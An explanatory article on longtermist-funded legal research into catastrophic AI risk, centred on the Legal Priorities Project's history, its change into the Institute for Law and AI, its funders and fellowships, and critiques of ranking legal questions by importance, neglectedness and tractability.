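# Longtermist-funded legal research on AI risk: organizations, questions and critics

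## Background: how legal scholarship works and what longtermist donors wanted from it

Since about 2019, longtermist donors, who give priority to the long-term future, have funded legal scholarship on very large harms from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known recipient is the Legal Priorities Project, a research organization that later became the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). Its researchers and their allies have asked who should pay when an AI system causes a disaster, how much computing power a developer may use before special duties apply, and whether AI agents should refuse to break the law for their users.

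Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because most people who could ever live would live later. A longtermist choosing between a bill that makes cars slightly safer and one that slightly lowers the chance of human extinction would count, in favor of the second, everyone who might be born over the coming millennia. Many longtermist donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. "Longtermist-funded" describes work that longtermist donors pay for wholly or largely, with the long-term future or global catastrophic risk in view, whether or not the researchers are longtermists themselves.

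An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. An engineered virus that could kill everyone is an example. Catastrophic risk also includes disasters from which humanity would recover, such as an AI-assisted attack that left a large country without electricity for months. Catastrophic-risk AI law is legal research on harms of this size, regardless of who funds it. Much of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023 but no longer is, so a lawyer drafting a rule for frontier models has to decide how the rule will keep up with newer models.

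### What legal scholars produce

Doctrinal work sets out what the law is on a point that statutes and past cases leave unclear, such as whether a court would treat a chatbot as a "product" and so apply the law of defective products to it. Normative work argues for what the law should be. Empirical work uses data to find out what law does in practice, for instance whether a cap on damages lowers the total that victims of medical malpractice receive.

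Doctrinal and reformist scholarship are hard to separate. In *On Legal Scholarship*, the law professors West and Citron use "reformist" for scholarship that proposes new statutes or regulations, such as the argument that buyers of bad financial products should have the same remedies as buyers of bad toasters. They class doctrinal work as normative too, because they think the best reading of an unclear law is the one that makes it most just. They believe doctrinal and reformist writing still make up most of the field, although the doctrinal part may be shrinking as legislatures, rather than judges, make more of the law. Legal theorists, historians and critics do other kinds of work, and often propose no change to the law.

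A reader can check an empirical claim against the data and, up to a point, a doctrinal claim against the cases. In research on AI risk, a proposal for a law on machines that do not exist yet is much harder to check, and much depends on which question the author chose to ask.

### How professors choose topics and publish

Law professors in the United States are paid to do research as well as teach. Michael Risch, a law professor, wrote in The Faculty Lounge's *The Place of Legal Scholarship in the Academy* (2015) that every professor at his former university, in law and other subjects, filled out a form dividing the year's effort among teaching, scholarship and service, with between 20% and 40% for each. Deans used the percentages to judge merit pay. Professors generally choose their own research subjects. But they need to publish, because law review articles bring tenure and higher pay, as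 the ABA Journal reported in *The Costs of Legal Scholarship*. Aspiring law professors often spend a year or two on a fellowship. The University of Pennsylvania's Sharswood Fellowship, listed in the University at Buffalo's *Law Faculty Research Funding*, gives them two years of research, writing and teaching.

Legal scholars usually share a finished draft with colleagues, at workshops and on SSRN, an online archive where anyone can read papers before publication. They then send it to law reviews, the journals that law schools publish and law students edit. Lawyers may be discussing an article on SSRN a year or more before it appears in print, according to Hunter's Query, a research guide from Brigham Young University.

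*Legal scholarship* (Reinstein and Dylan R., 2024) describes, from an assistant professor's perspective, a submission system that would surprise most scientists. The two main submission windows each year are in February and August, and an author can submit the same paper to 50 or 100 journals at once. Students may read the abstract and perhaps the introduction before deciding whether to continue. The first offer tends to come from a lower-ranked journal, and the author uses it to press higher-ranked journals for a quick decision. At Washington University, a committee of seven student articles editors reads submissions first, as the editor-in-chief explains in WashU's *Leading the Law Review*.

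Law reviews accept articles quickly. *Law Review Submission Insights* (2026), a report by Scholastica, whose software 747 law reviews use, gives an average of 19 days from submission to acceptance in 2025, for articles with a median length of more than 21,000 words. Editors sent out 14 rejections for every acceptance, but one article can collect dozens of rejections and still be published, so the ratio overstates how hard it is to publish. In *The Coming Law Review Shortage*, Fagan (2025) offers back-of-the-napkin estimates of roughly 5,000 articles a year, before language models began to speed up drafting, and about 5,600 places to publish them. If these estimates are roughly right, a competent article could nearly always be published somewhere, and authors were competing for prestige. The George Washington Law Review told Fagan that it had received more than 2,500 submissions for eight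 places.

Expert review is the exception at law reviews. The University of Chicago Law Review's *Submissions to The Law Review* says its editors occasionally ask specialists for an opinion. Adam Levitin, a law professor, complained in Credit Slips' *It's Time to Get Rid of Law Reviews* (2025) that student selection pushes authors towards big policy debates and away from important technical questions, and rewards them for overclaiming. He does not think peer review would fix this. Referees are good at checking methods, he argues, but they tend to judge a normative article by whether they agree with it. One of two referees at a specialist journal rejected the idea that the antitrust problem described in his first article, on payment cards, could exist. Students at UCLA, who had no view on the matter, later accepted the article. Virginia Law Weekly's *Goodbye to Law Reviews* offers a milder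 defense of the system, arguing that professors already get criticism from their peers online and in workshops, and that shoddy work that fools students will not advance a career.

These habits both help and hurt papers on a new subject such as AI catastrophe. An author does not need to convince a panel of established technology lawyers that the danger is real, and the topic is the kind of large policy question that Levitin expects students to like. But Fagan notes that student editors also treat an author's affiliation and past publications as signs of quality, which puts a researcher at an unknown institute at a disadvantage. A law review placement is therefore weak evidence that specialists found an argument sound, and better evidence that second-year law students found it clear and interesting.

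### Who pays for legal research

Students pay for most American legal scholarship, because their tuition pays the professors who do the research. All but a handful of American law schools are "tuition dependent", according to Above the Law's *Where Law Schools Get Their Money* (2013).

Harvard Law School, then the wealthiest in the country, ran fundraising drives in 1882, 1915–1920 and 1925–1927, and missed its target every time. The last drive sought $5 million and drew about $2.25 million in pledges. Kimball (2013), in *Charity, Philanthropy and Law School Fundraising*, attributes the failures to the lack of a persuasive reason to give. The major philanthropists of the period wanted to eliminate the root causes of social problems and looked to natural science for the means. Medical schools could cite laboratory and hospital results, but law professors could not explain in similar terms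 how their research served the public, and law schools stayed dependent on fees.

Legal research is also cheap. A law professor without a grant still has a salary, a library and a research assistant or two, whereas a biologist without one has no laboratory. US universities spent $444 million on legal research in fiscal year 2024, out of $117.6 billion for all fields, according to *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, a table from NCSES, the US government's center for science statistics. The federal government paid for about 10% of the legal research, against 55% of research overall. Universities covered 56% of the legal total from their own funds, against 26% overall. Their true share is probably higher, because the survey omits sabbaticals and other paid leave. For this reason, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences treats its humanities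 figures from the same survey as lower bounds in *Research and Development Expenditures at Colleges and Universities*.

Legal research gets some outside money, but it lacks the large public grant system that decides which projects go ahead in the sciences. The National Science Foundation has a program for law and social science, and the National Institute of Justice funds work on criminal justice. Both appear in a list of funders kept by the Association of American Law Schools (AALS). Nonprofit organizations supplied 16% of spending on legal research in the NCSES table, or about $72 million, compared with 6% across all fields.

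A grant-funded institute outside a law school is unusual for a different reason. It has no tuition income, offers no tenure, and can hire people to work on questions its directors have already chosen. West and Citron distinguish reformist scholarship from a think tank's white paper partly because the scholar is not bound to a client's or sponsor's agenda. A tenured professor can meet that standard more easily than an institute that needs its next grant, and readers know this. Risch wrote that he had not sought all the outside money he could have, because people tend to judge scholarship by its funder.

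### Why donors turned to lawyers

The case for involving lawyers in AI risk starts from developers' decisions. A company about to release a powerful model has to consider whether a statute requires it to test the model first, what a court might make it pay if the model helps someone cause a disaster, and what it has promised its customers, insurers and cloud providers by contract. A change in any of these gives a profit-seeking company a reason to behave differently. Existing law can also apply to AI without mentioning it. Christoph Winter, who founded the Legal Priorities Project, made this point in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021). Legislators write laws in abstract terms, and general product safety rules already apply to products that nobody had in mind when the rules were passed. Winter wanted people to ask how current law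 would resolve a case before they designed new regulation for it.

One of Winter's examples came from criminal law. Someone who burns down a house may be punished for endangering life even if the house turns out to be empty, because the arsonist took the chance that somebody was inside. Winter suggested that the same reasoning might apply to building transformative AI without making sure it would not go horribly wrong, even if nobody yet understood the exact risk or whom it threatened. A prosecutor would still have to show that the danger was real, which is the point in dispute.

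Winter looked to courts in particular because people who are not yet born cannot vote and have no lobby, and judges in liberal democracies often protect groups that lose out in elections. He also thought litigation might add something new, since most others who worked on the long-term future were already addressing legislators. He said he was unsure about this and that his organization was still looking into it.

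Scholars have changed the law before, though seldom quickly. West and Citron note that scholars had written extensively about the sexual harassment of women at work before the law recognized it as a form of sex discrimination. A donor with a long horizon could reasonably hope for something similar on AI. But West and Citron also report that some judges boast of not reading law reviews. And Winter doubted that large legal shifts, such as the adoption of human rights, begin with legal procedures; they may begin earlier, with changes in how people think.

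The work that followed drew on several fields of law. Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Constitutional law limits what a government may do, including what it may order an AI company to disclose. Administrative law governs the agencies that write and enforce detailed rules. EU law binds companies that sell in the European Union, including American ones. International law sets obligations between states, largely through treaties, and would matter if governments agreed to restrain dangerous AI together.

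Scholars elsewhere had long studied technology through privacy, discrimination and the power of online platforms. The Legal Priorities Project proposed to start from the world's largest problems and work back to the legal questions, which it called legal priorities research. Whether funding this work made a difference depends on what the recipients studied and what they would have done without the money. A law professor writing on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2015) said that grants had allowed him and a colleague "to do better and faster what we would have liked to do anyway", and had perhaps moved some projects up their list. Such grants speed up scholarship without changing its direction much. A grant has a larger effect if it turns a privacy scholar towards extinction risk or keeps a young lawyer out of a corporate firm.

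## The Legal Priorities Project and its change into the Institute for Law and AI

The Legal Priorities Project began in an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. Its founders originally dated the idea to the fall of 2018, and EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*, an entry in the movement's online encyclopedia, gives the same year. The organization now dates its start to 2019, when, according to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched the project at Harvard with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. Both dates could be right if the group discussed the idea for some months before setting up an organization.

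Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, provided the first two rounds of funding on the advice of Effective Giving, which helps wealthy donors choose charities. The founders registered a nonprofit company, ran a small summer fellowship and launched the project publicly in late 2020. They chose four "cause areas", the effective altruist term for broad problems a donor might want to reduce: the governance of advanced AI, risks from synthetic biology, extreme climate change, and the design of institutions. They also considered founding a center at a leading American or British law school within two years. The organization has stayed independent, though it has an office in Cambridge and Winter now teaches at the university there.

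After publishing a research agenda in early 2021, the Legal Priorities Project worked on a wide range of subjects. Its report on 2022 lists studies of what ordinary people think "existential risk" means, whether people in different cultures favor legal protection for future generations, and how to align AI systems that act as judges. One researcher wrote about extreme climate change. John Bliss, a law professor spending a year with the project, studied existential risk advocates as a social movement. The team also contributed to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which gather states' existing obligations on dangers such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons and unaligned AI.

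Journals and book editors accepted seven of the project's peer-reviewed papers in 2022, five of them as book chapters. The project had the equivalent of only 3.6 full-time researchers, and it believed its output was much higher than that of similar academic groups. It based this comparison on its own experience and gave no figures for those groups.

The project had more difficulty hiring senior researchers. In early 2022 it advertised four senior research posts and received 79 applications, ten of them from full or associate professors. It hired one person, Matthijs Maas, who had already been one of its summer fellows. Most of the other applicants were new to longtermism, and the project called the shortage of senior legal researchers who knew the subject its main bottleneck. This shortage helps explain why such a small organization put so much effort into students.

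### The turn to AI in 2023

In its report on 2022, written after the release of GPT-4, the project announced that AI would become central to its research. The shift had already started in 2022. The project now expected transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) considerably sooner than before. It admitted that it had not foreseen this change when it set its earlier priorities.

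Shorter timelines led the project to put more work into US law and relatively less into international law, because an American company would probably build transformative AI if it arrived soon. They were also a reason to write policy reports and short primers, which can reach officials faster than academic articles and can be written for a particular decision.

The project also saw an opportunity, because ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 had persuaded legal academics and policymakers to take AI seriously. Researchers were beginning to agree on some useful measures, such as safety evaluations of new models, and these measures needed legal detail. But the project worried that governments might recognize AI's power while neglecting alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Hasty legislation could then lock in bad rules for years.

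The project reported that academics and policymakers had become less receptive to explicitly longtermist work. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, had collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the best-known donors to longtermist causes. The project also expected diminishing returns from further research on legal protection for future generations in general, because it thought it had already made much of the case for such protection. It planned no major new projects on the subject and fewer studies like its survey of law professors.

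It is difficult to tell how far the FTX collapse drove the change, because the project gained good reasons both to work on AI and to stop talking about longtermism within a few months. LawAI's current, simpler account is that its founders explored several fields, became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge, and saw a gap in rigorous research on it. The stated mission also changed from mitigating existential risk and promoting the flourishing of future generations to promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law in the age of AI". Some of this is a change of vocabulary, since the 2023 strategy still justified the focus on AI by the existential risk it posed, but the staff also dropped whole lines of research, which a rebranding would not have required.

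The report named four areas of US law as examples of where the project might have some influence:

- Compute governance uses control over specialized chips, and the computation they perform, to govern AI development.
- Section 230 is a provision of a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post. A court may have to decide whether it also protects a company whose model generated the harmful text.
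- The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and a developer could invoke it against rules on what its models produce or what it must disclose.
- Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. An agency that tried to regulate frontier models under an old statute could lose in court for this reason.

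The project also wanted to experiment with how it evaluated laws. Its "Most Important Case Hypothesis" was that a law's total effect on society may depend mostly on how well it handles a few extreme cases. If the hypothesis holds, a liability rule that sensibly resolves thousands of complaints about faulty chatbots could still be bad overall if it gives developers no reason to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic. The team proposed asking forecasters how much a given law would change the probability of a specific disaster, and testing how judges and ordinary people would read a term such as "existential risk" before legislators put it in a statute.

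The survey method is fairly conventional. The forecasts are harder to trust, because the events are rare or unprecedented and forecasters get little feedback on whether they were right. The project acknowledged that the hypothesis might fail entirely and expected to spend most of its research time on more traditional legal analysis.

The Legal Priorities Project changed its name after it changed its strategy. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker in effective altruism, still used the old name for a grant dated August 2023 in Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project*, a database of such grants. The underlying company did not change. The donation page *Institute for Law & AI* lists the same tax number for the institute that US filings list for Legal Priorities Inc.

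### Growth since 2022

The Legal Priorities Project spent about $1.1 million in 2022 and had 6.1 full-time-equivalent staff, including closely involved contractors. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* gives expenses of $5.1 million and a staff of 28, up from 20 a year earlier. Spending and staff both grew about 4.6-fold in three years, although the staff numbers are not strictly comparable because the later one is a headcount. LawAI planned to expand its staff by another 50% in 2026.

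LawAI's 2025 spending was a little over 1% of what US universities spent on legal research in fiscal year 2024, but LawAI concentrates on one subject instead of covering contracts, tax, family law and other fields as law schools do. About 71% of its spending went to staff, and the rest paid for events, offices, contractors and the seasonal research fellows.

LawAI has three research teams. One works on US law and policy, and another on EU law, especially the rules for general-purpose AI models. The third, called Legal Frontiers, develops ideas for issues that legislators have not yet addressed, such as AI agents that refuse to break the law. The institute also advises legislatures and regulators. Its main bases are in Washington and Cambridge.

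In 2022, two of the Legal Priorities Project's five directors, O'Keefe and Jade Leung, worked at the AI developer OpenAI. O'Keefe led a policy team there before becoming LawAI's director of research.

### Fellowships and what the alumni did next

The summer fellowship pays law students, doctoral candidates and more senior researchers to spend about ten weeks on a legal question. In an overview of its programs, the Legal Priorities Project reported 72 applicants for six places in 2020 and 148 for 15 places in 2021. In 2022 it instead ran a one-week Summer Institute in Oxford, which received 473 applications and accepted 35 people.

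LawAI received 638 fellowship applications in 2024 and 6,089 in 2025, which it describes as growth of 9.5 times. The 2025 total seems to include applications for a new winter fellowship, because only 4,971 people applied for the summer one. If all 638 applications in 2024 were for the summer fellowship, applications to that program grew nearly eightfold. Growing public interest in AI may explain some of this large increase, and the number of applicants is a poor measure of their quality.

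In the first two years, fellows mostly worked on topics they had proposed themselves. Colin Bradley, a 2021 fellow, published two of his projects in the Yale Law Journal and the Stanford Law Review, where few lawyers publish at any stage of their careers. One was about whether the Constitution requires states to count the total population when they draw electoral districts. The publications were a success for Bradley and helped the fellowship's reputation, but a donor worried about extinction might have wondered how the research reduced that risk. The project later decided that fellows would choose from a list of topics drawn up by its staff and partner organizations, so that decision-makers would be more likely to use the results.

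Several early fellows stayed in the field. Maas and José Villalobos joined the Legal Priorities Project as researchers. Cecil Abungu, a 2020 fellow, founded the ILINA Fellowship in Nairobi, and Amal Sethi, a 2021 fellow, co-organized a conference on longtermism and law in Hamburg. Former staff went to the Centre for the Governance of AI and Rethink Priorities, two research organizations with roots in effective altruism.

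More recent alumni have moved into government. In 2025, two former LawAI research scholars joined the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and two more had accepted offers to start in 2026. These moves may be the most practical result of the training programs. A lawyer inside a small regulator can affect how it interprets an ambiguous rule more directly than an article, which someone has to read first.

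It is less clear how many of these people would have found similar jobs anyway. One participant in the 2022 Summer Institute reported turning down an offer from a corporate law firm and looking for policy work instead. But the project collected such stories from its own participants and did not follow up on the applicants it rejected.

Its admissions figures are another reason for caution. About 85% of applicants had little or no previous exposure to longtermism, but only 40% of participants did. This works out to places for 21 of the 71 applicants who already knew the ideas and 14 of the 402 who did not, so applicants in the first group were more than eight times as likely to attend. They may have written better applications, but they were also the most likely to have gone into this work without the program.

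### Where the money came from

Between late 2019 and the end of 2022, the Legal Priorities Project applied for 14 grants. Funders awarded ten in full and three in part, and one was still pending. The project acknowledged that it relied mainly on large grantmakers within effective altruism and wanted more varied funding. It expected this to be difficult because an organization that picks neglected topics has, almost by definition, few other funders to approach.

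In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave the project $265,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Six people evaluated the applicants, and the process favored organizations that excited at least one evaluator over those that everyone mildly liked. In the same round, Tallinn supported AI governance research by Robert Trager, who later joined LawAI's board. According to the EA Forum entry, the project also received more than $130,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations.

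The largest early donor was probably the FTX Future Fund, which the entry credits with giving nearly $1.2 million by July 2022. The fund's launch announcement names Bankman-Fried as the main source of its money. The Legal Priorities Project raised about $1.3 million in all of 2022, so the Future Fund may have supplied most of that. If so, the project lost its biggest funder, as well as some of its audience, when FTX collapsed. Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of the fund's four staff members, later co-wrote LawAI's article on law-following AI.

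Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, then made three grants that were modest by its standards. It mainly directs the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It recommended $170,000 for general support, which Longterm Wiki dates to June 2023. It also gave $75,000 for the summer fellowship in law and AI, and $34,000 for research on litigation in South Asia that might advance animal rights, pandemic prevention or AI safety. The grants total $279,000, or about three weeks of LawAI's spending in 2025.

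Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a profile that the grant-search company compiled from US tax returns, lists a much larger grant of $4,974,689 from the National Philanthropic Trust in 2024. This is nearly as much as LawAI spent in the following year.

| Recorded date | Named source | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $265,000 | General support |
| 2021 | Effective Ventures Foundation USA | $135,000 | General support |
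| By July 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Nearly $1.2 million | None given |
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $170,000 | General support |
| August 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $75,000 | Summer fellowship |
| 2023 | National Philanthropic Trust | $34,000 | "Human services" |
| 2024 | National Philanthropic Trust | $4,974,689 | "International" |
| 2024 | Vanguard Charitable | $245,000 | Recipient's exempt purpose |
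| 2024 | Future of Life Institute | $15,000 | Research on global governance institutions |

The National Philanthropic Trust probably did not choose LawAI on its own, because it runs donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving. A donor pays money into an account and can claim a tax deduction immediately. The trust then legally owns the money, and the donor later recommends which charities should receive it. When the trust pays a charity, its public tax return must list the recipient and the amount, but it doesn't have to name the donor whose account supplied the money, so outsiders can't use the return to trace the money back to the donor. Vanguard Charitable works the same way.

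The trust's gift of $34,000 in 2023 is the same size as Open Philanthropy's grant for research on litigation in South Asia, so Open Philanthropy probably sent that grant through the trust. The trust's return listed the gift under "human services", so these labels are a poor guide to what a gift funded. The nearly $5 million in 2024 may well have come from Open Philanthropy's donors too, but many unrelated donors hold accounts at the trust, and the sum could combine several gifts.

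The filings also omit gifts from individuals, who do not file public lists of them. Grantable's profile includes neither Tallinn's $265,000 nor the Future Fund's money, so its $5.5 million total for 2021 to 2024 is too low. Returns for later years may not be public yet.

LawAI could settle the question by naming its donors, but US law does not require it to. Its 2025 report thanks "a diverse group of organizations and individuals" without naming them. It also tells potential donors that their gifts help the institute stay independent of commercial and political influence, which outsiders cannot check without knowing who the donors are. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* recommends the institute to entrepreneurs who have promised part of their wealth to charity, and their gifts may be part of its funding. There is strong evidence that longtermist donors paid for the Legal Priorities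 Project up to 2023, and it is reasonable to infer from the institute's history that they also fund LawAI now.

### Allied organizations

Open Philanthropy has also funded legal work elsewhere. It recommended $846,265 for the Vista Institute for AI Policy, about three times as much as its three grants to the Legal Priorities Project combined. The grant covered Vista's running costs and its effort to build an academic field around AI law and policy. Another grant, of $19,783 to Touro College, supported Gabriel Weil's legal research on AI governance.

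The Center for Law and AI Risk encourages legal scholars to work on AI safety. One of its directors, University of Houston law professor Peter Salib, was a visiting senior fellow at LawAI in 2025.

Tallinn and Moskovitz have recently backed organizations closer to legal practice. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended at least $840,000 from the two men for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an American advocacy group. It also recommended at least $681,000 from Tallinn for the Legal Safety Lab, a Dutch foundation, and further money for Abungu's program in Nairobi. LawAI is not on that round's list, though it may not have applied.

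Many scholars affiliated with these organizations have other employers. LawAI's 2025 report lists Weil as a non-resident senior fellow and more than half a dozen other law professors as research affiliates. Their universities pay their salaries, so an affiliation with LawAI does not by itself make their articles longtermist-funded.

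## Ranking legal questions by importance, neglectedness and tractability

Law professors rarely have to show that the topic of an article deserved their time more than another topic. The Legal Priorities Project wanted to make that comparison a field of research. When it launched in 2020, it said its researchers would decide which problems lawyers should study (the meta-level) and also study those problems themselves (the object level).

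The first full result was *Legal Priorities Research* (Winter, Schuett and colleagues), a ten-author research agenda published in January 2021. Winter and colleagues argue that cause prioritization, or comparing problems before choosing one to work on, is important and neglected in legal research. They selected four areas: AI, synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms, including dangerous ones), institutional design and meta-research. They left space governance and animal law for later. Meta-research replaced extreme climate change, which was on the project's original list.

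It is not obvious why the agenda postponed animal law. The agenda says that very few people worked on it from a longtermist perspective, which would normally raise its priority. But it also calls it highly uncertain whether small reforms or fundamental legal change would do more for animals. Two of the ten authors, Andrew Stawasz and Jeff Sebo, later argued on Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, that the two fields should advance together. They think giving animals legal status now could affect how later generations treat other beings whose interests matter.

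### The formula

Effective altruists commonly compare problems using the ITN framework, which stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving, which under its earlier name funded the Legal Priorities Project, created the framework. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a formula. The organization, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, developed this version with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford.

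A researcher would like to know how much good one more hour of work on a problem would do. This is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours divides it into three ratios. The essay *Against neglectedness*, which criticizes the framework, writes them out in full. With an hour as the unit of work, they are:

- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in work
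- Neglectedness = proportional increase in work ÷ extra hour

Multiplying the three ratios gives the good done per extra hour, which is the quantity the researcher wanted. "Share of the problem solved" and "proportional increase in work" cancel because each is at the bottom of one ratio and the top of the next.

Neglectedness enters the formula because an extra hour of work is a larger proportional increase when few people are already working on a problem. One more hour a year adds 0.1% to a problem that gets 1,000 hours, but only 0.0001% to one that gets a million. The reasoning is that people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later workers find less to do.

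80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale because problems differ so widely. Two extra points mean ten times as much, which lets it add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. By its count, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming, so factory farming scores more than six points higher for neglectedness.

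80,000 Hours' *Space governance* applies the framework to one of the two areas that the agenda postponed. 80,000 Hours thinks good rules for space could be enormously valuable in the long run. But several think tanks already study legal and defense issues in space, and 400 to 500 people work directly on the subject, so it only sometimes recommends working in the area.

### An illustrative comparison

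A researcher might have to choose between two questions. One is what power regulators have, or could lawfully get, to demand information from AI developers about dangerous models. The other is whether developers infringe copyright when they train models on protected books and pictures. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, and that governments could remove one hundredth of that risk, and would, if they had a complete answer to the information question. The answer would be worth $10 trillion × 1% × 1%, or $1 billion. Suppose also that ten people work on the question full time, or 20,000 hours a year in total, and that doubling their work would solve 5% of the problem. One more hour is a 20,000th of a doubling, so it does $1 billion × 5% ÷ 20,000 = $2,500 of good.

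A complete answer to the copyright question might save $2 billion in lawsuits and misdirected investment. Doubling the work on it might solve 10% of the problem, because cases are before the courts. But 200 people already work on it.

| | Information powers | Copyright in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a complete answer | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Share solved by doubling the work | 5% | 10% |
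| Hours of work a year | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Good done by one more hour | $2,500 | $500 |
| The same, if the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% | $250 | $500 |

The copyright question is twice as important and twice as tractable, but the information question is 20 times as neglected, so its overall score is five times as high. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% instead of 1%, a complete answer to the information question is worth $100 million, and the copyright question scores twice as high. The two scores are equal if the chance is 0.2%.

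A careful estimate of how many lawyers work on each question does little to settle the ranking, because people who have thought about AI risk for years disagree about its probability by far more than a factor of ten. On the 80,000 Hours scale, the information question leads by 1.4 points, but a tenfold change in the probability moves it by two. 80,000 Hours calls its figures extremely approximate and advises readers to use the scores only for relative comparisons.

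The Legal Priorities Project sometimes relied on expert judgment instead of numbers like these. Its report on 2022 describes how Laurens Prins, its head of legal strategies, looked for the best legal measures against biological catastrophe. He interviewed experts on biology and used their answers to list the main sources of risk, ten intermediate objectives and the people or bodies whose cooperation each would need. He then surveyed experts in science, public health, pharmaceuticals, law and grantmaking, who ranked the items by their potential to reduce the risk. The assumptions behind such a ranking are hard to see because they are part of the experts' judgment, but the survey draws on their knowledge of obstacles that an outsider would miss.

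### The Most Important Case Hypothesis

The Most Important Case Hypothesis, from the same report, extends this reasoning from research questions to laws. It holds that a few extreme cases may determine most of a law's effect. A "case" here is any situation the law affects, whether or not it reaches a court.

A law could cap the damages AI developers can owe and in return make ordinary claims much quicker to settle. If quicker settlement were worth $10,000 in each of 10,000 disputes, the law would do $100 million of good. But the cap would also give developers less reason to prevent a disaster. If it raised the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 50,000, the expected loss would be $200 million and the law would be harmful overall, whereas an increase of 1 in 200,000 would bring the expected loss down to $50 million and make the law beneficial.

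To judge this law, the project's forecasters would have to distinguish a 1 in 50,000 change in the probability of the catastrophe from a 1 in 200,000 change, although the catastrophe would almost certainly not happen in either case. The project hoped to learn from experiments with such forecasts how to assess proposals quickly when legislators suddenly became interested in a subject.

A law's effect on judges' decisions is easier to study than its effect on the chance of a disaster. Eric Martínez, Christoph Winter and Piotr Bystranowski planned to give real judges the same cases involving catastrophic risk but different laws to apply. They wanted to find out which laws led to safer decisions, and how likely judges were to intervene when the executive branch handled such a risk. The experiment could show how a judge would probably rule, but forecasters would still have to guess how much the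 ruling would lower the chance of, for example, a pandemic.

The project also tried to improve the cost-benefit analysis that government agencies use for new rules. In 2022 it ran a writing competition on how this analysis should treat catastrophic and existential risks, with prizes from $2,500 to $30,000. One judge had been a branch chief at the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former summer fellow, won first prize. The entries were anonymous, and the project's staff did not judge them.

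Even if one accepts the arithmetic, the hypothesis has a problem, because the law has to last until the extreme case arrives. If a liability rule works badly in thousands of everyday disputes, legislators may repeal it or judges may narrow it, and it will then do nothing to prevent the disaster. In an interview with Hear This Idea, Winter himself put the average lifespan of a constitution at only 16 years. Ordinary cases therefore matter to longtermists too, if only because they affect which laws survive.

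### Problems with the scores

A legal question may be neglected because it is a bad question. It may have an obvious answer, depend on facts about machines that nobody has built, or never need to be decided by a court. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only when other people ignore a problem for bad reasons, and suggests asking whether markets, governments or other altruists would solve it anyway. Copyright questions do poorly on this test because publishers and AI companies have money at stake and will pay lawyers to study them. AI companies will also pay lawyers to study regulators' information powers, but mostly to argue that those powers are narrow.

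Longtermists usually attribute the unjustified neglect of a question to society undervaluing future generations. 80,000 Hours endorses the argument that someone who cares about a group many times more than the average person does should expect to do correspondingly more good, by their own values, by working to help it. This is sensible advice for people who already hold those values, but it gives everyone else no reason to think the neglected question is worth researching.

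Existing work is also hard to count. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who are deliberately working on a problem, and allows for everyone else by lowering the tractability score. This matters a great deal in law. Few people study regulators' power to demand information from AI developers, but administrative lawyers have argued for generations about what an agency may demand from banks, factories and drug companies. Much of their work also applies to AI. A researcher who neither counts this work nor lowers the tractability score will overestimate what another article can add.

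The scores also depend on how broadly the researcher defines a question. Narrow, well-chosen problems tend to score higher than broad ones, so "malaria" looks more pressing than "global health". 80,000 Hours warns that someone with a motive could make a problem look better or worse by defining it differently. A lawyer could easily do this by comparing one promising question about AI catastrophe with the whole of copyright law.

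80,000 Hours finds tractability the hardest factor to score because it requires a prediction. In law, that prediction is largely about politics. The 5% in the example depends on whether Congress would pass a statute on AI disclosure and whether judges would uphold it. One election or Supreme Court decision could change the figure more than years of scholarship. Reinstein and Dylan R. similarly think it may be possible to predict whether a judge or legislator will read an article on a timely subject, but much harder to predict what the reader will do with it.

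Even a legal reform that is enacted may achieve little. Winter noted in the Hear This Idea interview that Nigeria and South Sudan wrote funds for future generations into their constitutions but never created them. A researcher who considered the problem solved once those provisions were adopted would have overestimated the value of the work behind them.

*Against neglectedness* raises a more basic objection to the formula. The middle terms cancel, so their values don't affect the answer, and any other quantity could be multiplied and divided in their place. The defense is that the three ratios are easier to estimate than the total, which is why 80,000 Hours separated them. This defense is only partly convincing for law, because a researcher can roughly count the lawyers in a field but has little basis for estimating what share of a legal problem a doubling of their work would solve.

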